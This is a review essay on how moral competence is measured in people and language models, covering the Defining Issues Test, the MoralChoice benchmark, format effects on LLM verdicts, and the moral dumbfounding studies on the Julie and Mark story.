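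Other research on intelligence is too mixed to settle this. *Intelligence and Moral Development* (2025), a historical review, criticises many studies for equating being in a gifted programme with being intelligent. It also describes a German study by Beißert and Hasselhorn of 129 children aged six to eight, who gave reasons for their views on picture stories about stealing sweets or picking on someone. The children's intelligence, measured with classification and pattern tasks, did not correlate with the quality of their moral reasoning. This is compatible with the finding of Sanders and colleagues, since skill with words is different from skill with patterns. But the children were much younger than the gifted adolescents, and the researchers used a different measure of moral reasoning.

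Some critics also object on political grounds. Nicholas Emler, whom Rest and colleagues list among them, argued with others in 1983 that Kohlberg's stages were political ideology disguised as development. The test's developers reject this, but they treat a correlation with civil-libertarian attitudes as evidence that the test works. *About the DIT*, from the Center for the Study of Ethical Development, also lists a separate index that serves as a proxy for a humanitarian, liberal outlook on moral issues.

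### Language models take the test

The Defining Issues Test suited the first chatbots because it is multiple-choice, so nobody had to grade essays. In *Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test*, Tanmay, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) gave it to several models. GPT-3 did no better than random ranking. ChatGPT, Llama2-Chat, PaLM-2 and GPT-4 did about as well as adult humans, and GPT-4 matched typical graduate students. *Potential Benefits of Employing Large Language Models in Research in Moral Education* (2023) gave ChatGPT a shorter version with three dilemmas, including the Heinz dilemma, and found that it performed comparably to undergraduates.

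Khandelwal and colleagues then tested three models in six languages. According to MINT Research's *Language Model Moral Competence*, a survey of the field, GPT-4 scored at the level of a graduate student in English, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. Scores were much lower in Hindi and Swahili, and ChatGPT and Llama2-Chat did no better than chance in Hindi.

ChatGPT probably scored lower in Hindi than in English because it understood the Hindi statements too poorly to rank them sensibly, not because its moral thinking was less mature in Hindi. If it had consistently preferred conventional (Stage 4) considerations, it would have scored zero, well below chance. Any written test has this problem when the test-taker reads the language badly, but it makes low human scores on the Defining Issues Test harder to interpret. A person with little schooling who struggles with the wording of the 12 statements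 may get a low score for the same reason, and researchers can't tell from the score alone whether the cause was poor comprehension or immature moral thinking.

The high scores are also hard to interpret. Kohlberg's stages are supposed to be general ways of thinking, but Tanmay and colleagues found that the models performed unevenly across dilemmas. A model trained on large amounts of educated writing could also learn which considerations educated people find important without using them in its own decisions. When a person chooses a principled statement, it is at least some sign that they have thought that way before, but nobody had good grounds to assume the same of GPT-4. Companies have since replaced all these models, but the difficulty remains, and researchers were still sorting models' explanations into Kohlberg's stages in 2026.

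### Fluency, schooling and content

People who say that scoring reasons rewards education may mean any of three things, and the evidence for them differs.

Critics who say that scoring reasons rewards education may mean that it favours fluent people, since someone who can put a reason into words scores higher than someone who has the same reason but can't express it. The gap between Kohlberg's interview and the Defining Issues Test is good evidence of this effect in people, and Huck Finn shows why it matters. The effect should be weaker among current language models, because nearly all of them write fluently. The risk with models is that they get credit for competence they don't have because their prose is fluent.

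The objection to scoring reasons may be that it favours people with more schooling. Snarey's review and research on the Defining Issues Test support the claim that scores rise with education, even though that test only asks respondents to choose from a list. Whether this is unfair depends on whether schooling makes people better at ethics, and the higher scores alone can't settle that.

Or they may mean that it favours harm-centred content by giving lower marks to equally developed arguments from loyalty or sanctity. The best evidence for this is Amy's treatment and the principles missing from Kohlberg's manual, though both concern a scale that favoured rights and justice in particular. The language-model results add little, because GPT-4's similar scores in English and Chinese could mean either that the content applies across cultures or that the model applied what it had learned from English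 text to every language.

A bias toward schooled or harm-centred answers would hurt a preacher who left school at 12 but argues brilliantly from the sanctity of life, while a bias toward fluent answers would not. A tongue-tied engineer who thinks entirely in terms of rights would be hurt only by the bias toward fluency. Examiners can help the engineer by letting people choose from a list or by watching what they do. To help the preacher, they need a broader rubric, of the kind that Snoswell and colleagues and Zhu and Lazar recommend.

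The answer about the dog that guarded the house is fluent and gives a reason. If a grader still marks it well below the harm answer, the most likely explanation is the content of that reason.

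## The case for scoring judgments alone

Instead of repairing the rubric, a researcher can stop grading justifications and score only judgments. The best argument for this is that it treats people equally. A cleaner and a professor may condemn the family that ate its dog in very different words, but their verdicts count the same. Nobody loses marks for saying "you're not supposed to do that", and the nurse who knows what to do for a dying patient but explains it badly gets full credit. The test also needs no grader, so nobody's taste in prose can influence the marks, and a language model gains nothing by sounding educated.

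Huck Finn would still fail a test that scored only judgments, because he would say yes if an examiner asked whether he ought to turn Jim in. A test would have to score what he does to give him credit, and a verdict on a written case is only a rough substitute for action.

### Counting verdicts

Early benchmarks such as ETHICS scored models only on their verdicts. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, defined a model's verdict more carefully. They wrote a survey called MoralChoice and gave it to 28 language models.

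The survey has 1,367 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In the 687 low-ambiguity scenarios, one action is plainly better. A driver, for instance, can wait for a pedestrian or accelerate and hit them. GPT-4 drafted these scenarios, three annotators judged each one, and the researchers kept those in which a majority saw a clearly preferable action. In the 680 high-ambiguity scenarios, either action is open to objection, and there is no answer key. In one, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks her child to help her die, and the child can assist or refuse.

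A language model answers a survey question in text, which may differ from one run to the next or when the question is reworded. Scherrer and colleagues therefore asked each question in six forms, using three templates and presenting the two actions in both orders. Depending on the template, the model had to pick A or B, repeat the action it preferred, or compare the two. They collected five or ten answers to each form and used a program to match every answer to one of the actions. The model's choice probability for an action is the share of answers that favour it, averaged over the six forms.

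The average can hide a great deal, so the researchers also computed a consistency score:

consistency = 1 − the average, over the six forms, of D(p_form ‖ p_mean)

p_form is the model's split between the two actions under one form of the question, and p_mean is its average split over all six forms. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another. The score ranges from 0 to 1 bit. The table shows how three hypothetical models would do on the mother's request, with ten answers to each form.

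| Imagined model | Refuses, when refusing comes first | Refuses, when refusing comes second | Choice probability of refusing | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks whatever comes first | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Leans towards refusing | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.7 | 0.85 |

The top two models have the same choice probability, but one shows a preference that doesn't hold when the order changes, while the other consistently shows no preference.

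In the low-ambiguity scenarios, most of the real models chose the sensible action. The exceptions were mostly very small models, though in a few scenarios at least seven of the 28 models strongly preferred the worse action, such as faking a foul in basketball. In the high-ambiguity scenarios, most models were undecided, as the researchers had expected. But GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Google's PaLM 2 had clear preferences that were largely the same, and all four leaned strongly towards refusing the mother. Scherrer and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences caused these leanings.

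Models have since become more decisive. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) tested 22 later models on 302 of the high-ambiguity scenarios. Nineteen leaned towards following the moral rule at stake, and for most companies, newer models leaned that way more strongly than older ones.

Only answers to the low-ambiguity half of MoralChoice can be marked right or wrong, and most models already did well on that half in 2023. On scenarios where people disagree, the survey can show what a model prefers, but not whether the preference reflects moral competence.

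### Inferring reasons from verdicts

A stronger version of the proposal is to infer a model's reasons from how its verdicts change from case to case. The fullest statement of this idea is *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), by Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities. The paper groups the difficulties of testing for competence under three headings.

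Haas and colleagues use the term "facsimile problem" for the risk that a model only imitates moral reasoning. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) explains that nothing in a model's architecture guarantees that the process behind a moral answer resembles the reasoning the answer displays. Haas and colleagues recommend questions that no model has seen, designed so that a model can't pass by guessing what the examiner wants to hear. According to UAB Reporter, one of their examples involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother.

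Moral multidimensionality means that many considerations bear on a case, and a competent judge has to tell them apart from details that don't matter. Haas and colleagues therefore want researchers to vary a range of relevant and irrelevant details in each question and see which ones change the verdict.

Moral pluralism is the fact that moral standards differ between cultures and between areas of life, such as medicine and friendship. Haas and colleagues don't think a clever test can remove the difficulty this creates for testing, and suggest that an international effort to develop culturally specific tests may be necessary.

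Their proposal about varying details appeals to people who distrust justifications, because it can work with verdicts alone.

### A worked example

Suppose Mara has promised to drive an elderly neighbour to a hospital appointment, and she doesn't turn up. A researcher varies two details of the story. The first is her reason for not coming, which is relevant to whether she did wrong. She either stayed in bed because she felt like it or stopped to help an injured cyclist. The second is whether she spent the previous evening at the gym or at choir practice, which is irrelevant. The researcher then asks two models whether it was wrong of her not to come.

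| Why Mara didn't come | The evening before | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed in bed | Gym | Wrong | Wrong |
| Stayed in bed | Choir | Wrong | Not wrong |
| Helped a cyclist | Gym | Not wrong | Wrong |
| Helped a cyclist | Choir | Not wrong | Not wrong |

A researcher who used only the top and bottom rows would give both models full marks. One who used all four could tell from the verdicts alone that Model A's verdict depends on why Mara stayed away, and Model B's on whether she sings in a choir.

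The pattern of right and wrong judgments matters more than the total. Model B gets two of the four rows right, but so would a model that condemned Mara every time. The second model ignores both details, while Model B responds to the wrong one, so they would need different remedies.

The table also doesn't show whether Model A is responding to the cyclist's injury or excuses Mara whenever she helps anyone. The researcher could test this by adding a version in which she stops to help a friend choose a sofa. Each new detail with two values doubles the number of versions, so five details make 32. Asking about each version in six forms, ten times per form, takes 1,920 questions about one broken promise. A model can answer them all, but no human volunteer would, so researchers have to divide the versions among many people.

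Researchers can also examine choices for other kinds of order. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) presents a test of transitivity, the principle that a model that ranks honesty above loyalty, and loyalty above kindness, should rank honesty above kindness.

### Building the variations

Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, produced varied cases in bulk. They began with a diagram of causes and effects, in which something that an agent does, or fails to prevent, leads to both a benefit and a harm. The diagram has three switches:

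- The harm is either a means to the benefit or a side effect.
- It either would or wouldn't have happened anyway.
- The agent either acts or fails to stop someone else from acting.

Together the switches give eight versions of any story. GPT-4 filled in the details for 50 scenarios, which made 400 dilemmas.

In one scenario, an architect called Noor can renovate a city park, but the work will temporarily deprive residents of a beloved recreation space. In one version, residents would keep the space if she did nothing. In another, the city has ordered construction anyway. In a third, Noor's colleague renovates the park, and Noor doesn't prevent it.

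The researchers asked 100 people, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 to rate 80 of these dilemmas. People thought an avoidable harm less permissible than an unavoidable one, and a harm used as a means less permissible than a side effect. Avoidability made more than twice as much difference as whether the harm was a means or a side effect. Both models followed the same pattern. Whether the agent acted or failed to intervene made no clear difference for people or models.

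These effects were weaker than the researchers had expected from earlier psychological studies. One explanation they offer is that readers may have assumed someone else would renovate the park if Noor didn't. In that case, the researchers changed a sentence but not the situation readers imagined. The same could happen with a model, so an unchanged verdict doesn't prove that the model is insensitive to the feature.

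Sauter and Schirmer's experiment shows how this approach can reveal more than a count of verdicts. They rewrote MoralChoice scenarios in up to three ways. One version spelled out the good that breaking the rule would do, another described the victims' suffering vividly, and a third replaced strangers with people close to the agent, such as family. Nearly every model became more willing to break the rule, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points.

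They then surveyed 132 people on 20 of the scenarios. People's judgments shifted most when the victims were close to the agent (12.2 points) and least when the text spelled out the benefits (8.3 points), whereas most models responded most strongly to the benefits. Agreement with people on the original scenarios also poorly predicted agreement on the shifts. GPT-4o mini matched people's original verdicts in 65% of scenarios, and OpenHermes, a small open model, matched them in 35%. Yet OpenHermes followed people's shifts more closely when the rewritten text stressed benefits or suffering, which a count of matching verdicts would not have shown.

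### Memorised verdicts

Critics object that a model can get verdicts right from memory. Models train on much of the internet, including the classic moral tests and decades of commentary on them. MoralChoice has been public since 2023, so a later model's high score on it is weak evidence of moral competence. MoralChoice also had GPT-4 answer scenarios that it had drafted.

Freshly generated cases, such as the one about Noor's park, help because no philosopher has published an opinion on them. But philosophers have argued about means and side effects for decades, and a model could have learned that distinction from their books. This seems less damaging than memorising answers, because a student who learns a distinction from a book and applies it correctly to new cases has learned something about ethics. To find out whether a model has done more than match a familiar pattern, researchers need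 cases where that pattern gives the wrong answer, as Haas and colleagues recommend.

Even then, two quite different processes could produce the same verdicts on every case a researcher tries. Researchers can trace some causes inside smaller models, but according to *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, they can't do so well enough to confirm that a verdict rests on the considerations that matter morally.

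### Verdicts that change with the format

Verdicts also shift for trivial reasons. Oh and Demberg re-examined a study that had given language models dilemmas from the Moral Machine experiment, in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must kill one group or another. The dilemmas it used to infer moral preferences were unbalanced. When the choice was between pets and people, "Case 1" saved the pets about three times as often as "Case 2" did. "Case 1" also tended to favour the old over the young and men over women. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore have appeared to prefer saving pets, the old and men.

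When the researchers relabelled the options "(A)" and "(B)", Llama 2 nearly always chose "(B)" or gave no valid answer, and most of its apparent preferences reversed. Oh and Demberg then balanced the dilemmas and posed them to four open models in 16 formats. The most consistent model, Llama 3.1 70B, gave the same answer in all 16 formats for 12.61% of the dilemmas. Random answers would match that often for only about 0.003% of them, so the model wasn't simply guessing, but its verdict on most dilemmas depended on the format. Accuracy stayed high across formats when one of the options killed nobody.

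Oh and Demberg also had to discard replies in which a model declined to choose because people would die either way. They regard this as a good response in principle, but the test accepts only two verdicts.

Trivial edits affect larger models less. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) added short, irrelevant emotional passages, such as a description of a foul smell, before MoralChoice scenarios. Unpleasant passages cut a small Llama model's probability of choosing the right action by more than 30% on average, even in the easy scenarios, but had no significant effect on GPT-4.1 in several of the tests.

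Other changes in presentation still affect models' verdicts. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 2,939 everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Trivial edits changed 7.5% of verdicts, about as many as asking again without edits. Retelling the story from a different point of view changed 24.3%. The study also compared three ways of asking for the verdict, including requesting the explanation first and giving no instructions. All three produced the same verdict only 35.7% of the time.

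This is a serious problem for a plain count of verdicts, since the score depends on an arbitrary choice of format. Averaging over many formats, as Scherrer and colleagues do, gives a steadier score, but a person consulting a chatbot uses only one. This is less of a problem for the stronger version, which can treat an option label as another irrelevant detail. If the verdict changes with the label, the researcher has learned something about the model's competence. But a relevant feature that shifts verdicts by 5 to 15 points is hard to detect when format changes shift them more, so the researcher needs many repetitions.

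Van Nuenen and Sachdeva worry that a model's verdict on a conflict may depend on how skilfully people present their side. Scoring judgments alone stops a model's own way of explaining itself from affecting its score, but it doesn't protect the people the model judges. A model could treat a cleaner more harshly than a professor because of how each tells the same story. Researchers could test for this by writing one conflict in both voices and comparing the verdicts.

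### Who decides what is relevant

Somebody still has to decide which details of a case are relevant. This was easy with Mara, but often it isn't. Sauter and Schirmer count closeness to the victim as a morally relevant dimension of a case, yet they also describe the willingness to break rules for one's own group as a "partiality bias". Their example is a law-abiding person who would smuggle illegal medicine for their own child but not for a stranger. A strict believer in impartiality would mark that person down, while someone brought up to put family first would be more troubled by a person who made no distinction.

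Philosophers would also disagree about the switches that Fränken and colleagues built in. Utilitarians judge acts by their outcomes, so whether a harm is a means or a side effect makes no difference in itself to them. A model that ignored this switch might be applying utilitarianism consistently, or it might have missed a detail of the case.

In the dog story, a researcher who thinks mainly about harm might vary whether the meat was safe and whether the children were upset, and treat whose dog it was as irrelevant. A model that condemned the meal only when the dog was the family's own would then look inconsistent, though it would be responding to the wrong described in the answer about the dog that guarded the house. Critics find this bias in rubrics. Here it would enter through the design of the cases, where it is harder to notice because nobody marks an answer down for its reasons.

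The choice of cases can have a similar effect. MoralChoice draws on the philosopher Bernard Gert's ten moral rules, which Scherrer and colleagues group under "Do not cause harm" and "Do not violate trust". A family that eats a dog killed by a car does not obviously cause harm or violate trust, so a survey built on these rules would be unlikely to include the story.

Researchers can reduce cultural bias by reporting how much each detail of a case changes a model's verdicts, without saying whether it should. Such a report describes the model's moral outlook and lets readers in Lagos and Oslo judge it by their own standards. Either could also object to a particular detail on the list. The report covers only the details researchers thought to vary, so if they never considered who owned the dog in a scenario, it would not show whether ownership affected the verdicts.

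## What moral dumbfounding shows about people who cannot give a reason

Someone who says only that you're not supposed to eat your own dog may have a reason she hasn't put into words, or she may have no reason at all. A test that scores reasons gives her the same low mark in both cases, and a test that scores only judgments doesn't need to distinguish them. Psychologists study people like her in research on moral dumbfounding, which means keeping a moral judgment while admitting or showing that one has no reason for it. They mainly disagree about whether people who fail to state a reason really lack one.

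### The interview about Julie and Mark

In *Moral dumbfounding*, Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000) interviewed about 30 undergraduates at the University of Virginia. The students heard a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister on vacation together in France. One night they decide it would be fun to have sex. Julie is already taking birth control pills, and Mark uses a condom. They enjoy it, decide not to do it again and keep it secret, which makes them feel closer to each other.

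At first, 20% of the students said this was OK. The interviewer played devil's advocate with those who condemned it. He reminded students who mentioned inbreeding that the story included two forms of contraception, and those who feared emotional damage that it ended happily. The interviewer also argued that an act isn't wrong just because it is disgusting. By the end, 32% said it was OK. Most students still condemned it, and many eventually said something like "I don't know, I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong."

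*The causal cognition of wrong doing* describes the four other parts of the interview. The students judged the Heinz dilemma and a story about cannibalism, and the researchers expected calm reasoning only about the first. The researchers also asked the students to drink juice after dipping a sterilized cockroach in it, and to sign away their souls after death. They predicted that students would refuse both requests without being able to say why.

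### Intuition first, reasons afterwards

Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, used the interview to support his social intuitionist model. In this model, a person who hears about Julie and Mark feels a flash of revulsion and immediately judges that they did wrong. She looks for reasons only if someone asks for them. Those reasons, or her disapproval alone, may then change other people's intuitions. She can also reason her way to a judgment, or change her mind by thinking a case over in private, but Haidt thinks this is less common.

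In Haidt's view, the students behaved like lawyers building a case, although they may have felt like judges weighing evidence. A judge who finds no evidence against the accused should acquit, but most of the students still condemned the act after losing every argument. Haidt infers that the arguments hadn't produced their judgment.

People who oppose abortion tend to believe that life begins at conception, and some psychologists had taken the belief to explain the opposition. Haidt replies with the same idea, that a gut feeling against abortion could equally well produce the belief. But the correlation can't show which came first, so it doesn't favor either explanation. *Moral judgment as information processing*, a review of this research, adds that most of the evidence for self-serving reasoning comes from judgments about oneself. People have a stake in those judgments, but the students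 had no stake in what Julie and Mark did.

Haidt presents the model as a plausible alternative, not an established fact. It also leaves open whether people who can't give a reason are still responding to one, which matters for moral competence. *Reasons or Rationalisations* (McHugh, McGann and colleagues, 2020) points out that Haidt doesn't clearly separate reasoning as a cause of judgments from reasons as a cause. A driver who brakes for a child in the road does no reasoning, yet the child is the reason she brakes. Similarly, the students may have condemned the act because Julie and Mark were siblings, without any argument about siblings. They would then have responded to a consideration, as Huck Finn responded to Jim, though whether it was morally relevant would still be an open question.

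### Reasons that the interview suppressed

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, argue that the students had ordinary reasons. In their view, people don't believe the siblings came to no harm, and they stop saying so because the interviewer has told them that this reason doesn't count.

In the first of three studies, 24 American undergraduates rated how believable parts of the story were on a scale from 0 to 100. They found it believable that the siblings would keep the secret (83), but not that the sex would leave the relationship undamaged (25) or have no bad consequences for the siblings and those close to them (20).

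The second study repeated the interview with 28 students, 21 of whom condemned the act. These students chose reasons from a printed list and could add their own. The interviewer then told nearly all of them that the siblings had taken every precaution and that "no harm has occurred or will occur". Nobody changed their verdict, but the average number of reasons students chose from the list fell from 2.04 to 0.28. Fifteen of the 21 said at some point that they had no strong reason and just felt it was wrong, the classic sign of dumbfounding. Yet when the interviewer asked what they believed, all 21 said they couldn't accept that there would be no bad consequences.

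The interviewer pointed out this inconsistency to 17 of the students, and all agreed they had been wrong to drop their reasons. Some couldn't explain why they had done it. Most of the others said they had felt pressured, or had assumed they were supposed to answer as if harm were impossible.

Students dropped some reasons that the interviewer hadn't answered. The most popular item on the list, which 12 of the 21 chose, was that the siblings *could have* suffered emotionally. A happy ending doesn't show that Julie and Mark took no risk, just as someone who condemns drunk driving needn't change her mind when the driver gets home safely. Risk also seems to influence the verdict, because people judge such acts somewhat more harshly after reading about ways the acts could have ended badly.

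The study's most relevant result for the answer about the dog concerns the students who appealed to moral norms. Ten students added reasons of their own, all saying that the act broke a moral norm. Six of them at first said only something like "It's immoral", but all six gave an argument when the interviewer asked them to elaborate, for instance that incest is inherently immoral and this was incest. Yet seven of the ten called themselves dumbfounded soon after hearing that no harm had occurred, although the reasons they had added had nothing to do with harm. They seem to have concluded that only harm counted in this conversation.

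Someone who says "incest is immoral, and this was incest" at least identifies the rule she is applying, even if this adds little to "it's immoral". She may also have grounds for the rule that she doesn't mention. In their third study, Royzman and colleagues asked students who thought that breaking a moral norm is inherently wrong to explain why. About 71% appealed to the bad consequences for people in general. Somebody who says "you're not supposed to do that" may therefore be stating the conclusion of an argument about why a community is better off with the rule.

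The third study also tried to count the people who truly had no reason. Royzman and colleagues gave 53 students a series of surveys over a semester. A student could count as having no reason only if she accepted that the siblings' act was harmless and believed that breaking a norm is wrong only when it harms someone. Fourteen students met both conditions, and only four of them had condemned the act.

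The researchers interviewed these four. One withdrew her verdict, and another gave up the principle that harmless acts are fine. A third said he had only been reporting what society thinks. The fourth admitted that his views conflicted but kept them all, which makes him the only dumbfounded person among the 53, or about 2%. At the end of the original interview, 68% were still condemning the act.

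Royzman and colleagues also criticize the original researchers for deciding in advance what could count as a reason. Someone who refuses to drink cockroach juice because it would be revolting has a good reason, even if the juice is safe. More seriously, telling people that disgust doesn't make an act wrong rules out arguments from the ethics of divinity. The interviewer was in effect using a rubric whose only criterion was harm, and recorded anyone who didn't meet it as having no reason.

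The students' doubts about the happy ending don't prove that those doubts produced their verdicts. People might condemn an act first and then assume that something so wrong must end badly, although some psychologists hold that all moral judgment rests on perceived harm. Royzman and colleagues accept that this may have happened in their second study, but reply that the students sincerely held the beliefs either way, and so had a reason. That reply works well against the claim that the students could give no reason, but less well against Haidt, who claims only that reasons rarely cause the judgment.

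### Who counts as having a reason

The psychologist Cillian McHugh and colleagues have since run most of the experiments that defend dumbfounding. *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (2017) reports the first direct replication of the original interview, which had never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. Participants admitted to having no reason 17% of the time, and another 9% of the time they only declared that the act was just wrong. Many people chose this bare declaration when a computer version offered it as an answer. When the researchers replaced it with an admission of having no reason, the share choosing that option fell to 20% in a college sample and 16% online. People are evidently much more willing to say that something is just wrong than to say that they can't think why. This fits Royzman's view that a bare declaration expresses a position, though it could also mean that people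 find the admission embarrassing.

McHugh and colleagues' main objection to Royzman's count is that people can agree with a reason without having based their judgment on it. In their example, Pat doesn't want to go swimming because getting changed and dried is too much effort. Pat's friend John adds that a surfing competition will have filled the beach anyway, and Pat says "Yeah exactly!" The crowd is another reason not to go, but Pat had decided before John mentioned it.

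For the same reason, a person who agrees on a questionnaire that incest might damage a relationship may not have condemned Julie and Mark on that ground. In *Reasons or Rationalisations*, the researchers therefore asked people to explain their judgment in their own words straight after reading the story. They counted a person as having a reason only if she mentioned it unprompted and also agreed with it on the questionnaire. They interpreted mentions generously, accepting "it's just wrong" as an appeal to a norm.

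The table shows how many people chose "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason", first among all participants and then among those who remained in the analysis under each rule.

| Study | Everyone | After removing people who agreed with a reason | After removing people who agreed with a reason and had mentioned it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 of 110 (18%) | 0 of 14 | 8 of 52 (15%) |
| 2 | 21 of 111 (19%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 9 of 61 (15%) |
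| 3 | 88 of 502 (18%) | 9 of 84 (11%) | 52 of 294 (18%) |

McHugh and colleagues then compared the two rules on people who had said there was nothing wrong with what the siblings did. These people can't have had a reason that led them to condemn it, since they didn't condemn it. Royzman's rule still excluded 53% to 56% of them, depending on the study, because they had agreed with one of the reasons on the questionnaire. The newer rule wrongly excluded 5% to 8%.

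This is good evidence that agreeing with a reason is a poor guide to whether someone's judgment rests on it. A person can expect the siblings' relationship to suffer and still think it acceptable for adults to take that risk. But the comparison covers only one kind of mistake, and only among people who approved of the act. The newer rule can lead to the opposite mistake with people who condemned it. Someone whose judgment rests on the danger to the family, but who didn't write that down, stays in the analysis and can count as dumbfounded. The studies were supposed to find out whether such people exist, and a rule that requires them to state their reason can't settle that.

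McHugh and colleagues also tested whether people apply the harm principle consistently, by asking about boxing, contact sports and risky activities in general. In the second study, only one person in 111 condemned all three. This counts against the idea that people judge by a blanket rule against anything that might hurt someone, but few people would defend such a rule anyway. The researchers accept that people may still be applying narrower principles. For example, a mother who lets her son play rugby can consistently object to siblings who put their relationship at risk.

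They have a better point about the four students in Royzman's last interview. Four out of 53 is significantly more than zero, and three of the four were dropped from the count only after an interviewer had pointed out their inconsistencies and invited them to revise their answers. Social pressure, which may produce dumbfounding in the other interview, may also have removed it in this one.

The two sides' results are closer than their conclusions suggest. In the largest study, 88 of 502 people said they couldn't think of a reason, but only nine of those had also rejected every reason on the questionnaire. Those nine are 1.8% of all participants, almost the same as Royzman's one in 53. Estimates for the sibling story therefore run from about 2% to 18%, and most of the gap comes from people who agree with a reason when they see it but say they have none. There was a similar gap between the Defining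 Issues Test and Kohlberg's interview.

### Learning a rule without its reasons

McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)*, suggest how someone could reliably judge an act wrong without being able to say why. They think people learn to sort acts into right and wrong much as they learn to sort animals or fruit, by seeing many cases and treating each as a member of its category. With practice the sorting becomes automatic. If people also argue about a kind of act, they pick up reasons. They rarely argue about taboos, so they get a lot of practice condemning incest but almost none explaining why it is wrong. In 2016, for example, a committee of the Scottish parliament took less than a minute to reject a petition to legalize incest between consenting adults, and held no debate.

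People also struggle to give reasons for judgments outside morality. In experiments that McHugh and colleagues cite, people struggled to explain why they did or didn't count an imaginary creature as a cat. Nobody would conclude from this that they can't recognize cats. The comparison supports the critics of scoring reasons, but only to a point, because we can check independently whether an animal is a cat, and so show that people sort cats well. When people reliably sort cases of incest or dog-eating, this shows only that they learned what those around them condemn.

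If people have reasons they have never rehearsed, their ability to state them should depend on the conditions in which they are asked. McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Load Can Reduce Reason-Giving in a Moral Dumbfounding Task*, found that people may give fewer reasons when they have less attention to spare. A tired nurse at the end of a shift may therefore explain herself less well than she would have that morning, even though her grasp of ethics hasn't changed.

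### Dumbfounding outside the West

Until recently, all the evidence for dumbfounding came from Western participants. In *Just wrong?*, McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested for it in 42 students at a Chinese university, 181 Indians who were mostly in their early twenties, and 253 people from 24 countries, mainly in the Middle East and North Africa. Another 123 Chinese students judged only the cannibalism story.

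Working on a computer, participants read a story, rated the act in it from 1 (morally wrong) to 7 (morally right), and said how confident they were. They then read three counterarguments, and after each one they said whether they still thought the act was wrong and whether they had a reason. Next, they saw a page that defended the act and asked how it could be wrong. They could answer that nothing was wrong with it, that it was wrong and they could give a valid reason, or that it was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason. Only people who chose the last answer were counted as dumbfounded. Those who claimed to have a reason then had to type it, and everyone rated the act again.

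This measure is deliberately strict. In earlier work the researchers also counted bare declarations as dumbfounding, but here they left them out to avoid Royzman's objection. Someone who claimed to have a valid reason and typed "you're not supposed to do that" did not count as dumbfounded.

For the third sample, the researchers replaced the incest and cannibalism stories, which they thought might offend, with two from the study by Haidt, Koller and Dias, including the one about the family that ate its dog. The table gives the share of each sample that chose the dumbfounded answer.

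| Story | Chinese students | Indian sample | Mainly Middle Eastern and North African sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heinz steals a drug to save his wife | 19% | 11% | 12% |
| Someone pushes a person off a bridge to save five others | 21% | 26% | 19% |
| A brother and sister have sex | 17% | 18% | not used |
| A lab assistant eats meat from a corpse | 31% | 24% | not used |
| A son breaks a promise to his dying mother | not used | not used | 9% |
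| A family eats its dead dog | not used | not used | 16% |
| Dumbfounded at least once | 50% | 49% | 39% |

Among the 123 Chinese students who read only the cannibalism story, the figure was 38%. Not everyone in the third sample answered every question. Of the 215 people who answered the dog question, 130 said they could give a reason why eating it was wrong, 44 saw nothing wrong, and 41 (19%) thought it was wrong but couldn't think of a reason.

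These rates resemble the 11% to 25% that the researchers had found in Western samples with the same measure, so judging by nationality, dumbfounding doesn't seem peculiar to the West. But in every sample and for every story, far more people said that they had a reason, or that nothing was wrong, than said that they couldn't think of a reason.

The bridge story raises a doubt about what the dumbfounded answer means. The most obvious reason against the act is that it kills someone, yet a quarter of the Indian sample said that it was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason. It seems unlikely that none of them had noticed the death. They may have meant that they couldn't think of a reason that outweighed the five lives, or one that hadn't already been challenged. McHugh and colleagues consider that people may choose this answer because they lack confidence in the reasons they have. They reply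 that the answer still fits the definition of dumbfounding, since these people keep the judgment while admitting that they can't support it. That justifies the label, but people who couldn't defend their reasons are in a different position from people who never had any.

The Indian and mixed samples took the survey in English, which may have made it harder for them to explain themselves. *Does a Foreign Language Make Us More Rational* (Dias Costa, 2026) argues that people working in a second language are less able to express themselves and give thinner justifications based on duties and rules. But language can't explain the whole result, because the Chinese students answered in Chinese and were dumbfounded about as often as the Indians.

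McHugh and colleagues also measured how individualist or collectivist people were, and found little connection with dumbfounding. In the Indian sample, people with a more competitive kind of individualism were slightly less likely to be dumbfounded, but this didn't appear in the other samples. If the effect is real, some people may produce reasons partly because they dislike losing and see having no reason as a failure.

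The study compares nationalities but provides almost no evidence about class. The Chinese participants were university students, the Indians were graduates, and undergraduates at an international university in Dubai recruited the third sample, largely through people they knew. In schooling, the participants were probably closer to Royzman's students in Philadelphia than to farmers or cleaners in their own countries.

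The two camps would probably disagree about how likely that farmer is to be dumbfounded. If dumbfounding comes from a lack of practice in arguing, people with less schooling should be dumbfounded more often. Royzman and colleagues expect dumbfounding to be especially hard to find among more traditional people, because such people can appeal to authority, duty and purity as well as harm. None of these experiments compared social classes, so they don't show which camp is right.

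### What a test of reasons would measure

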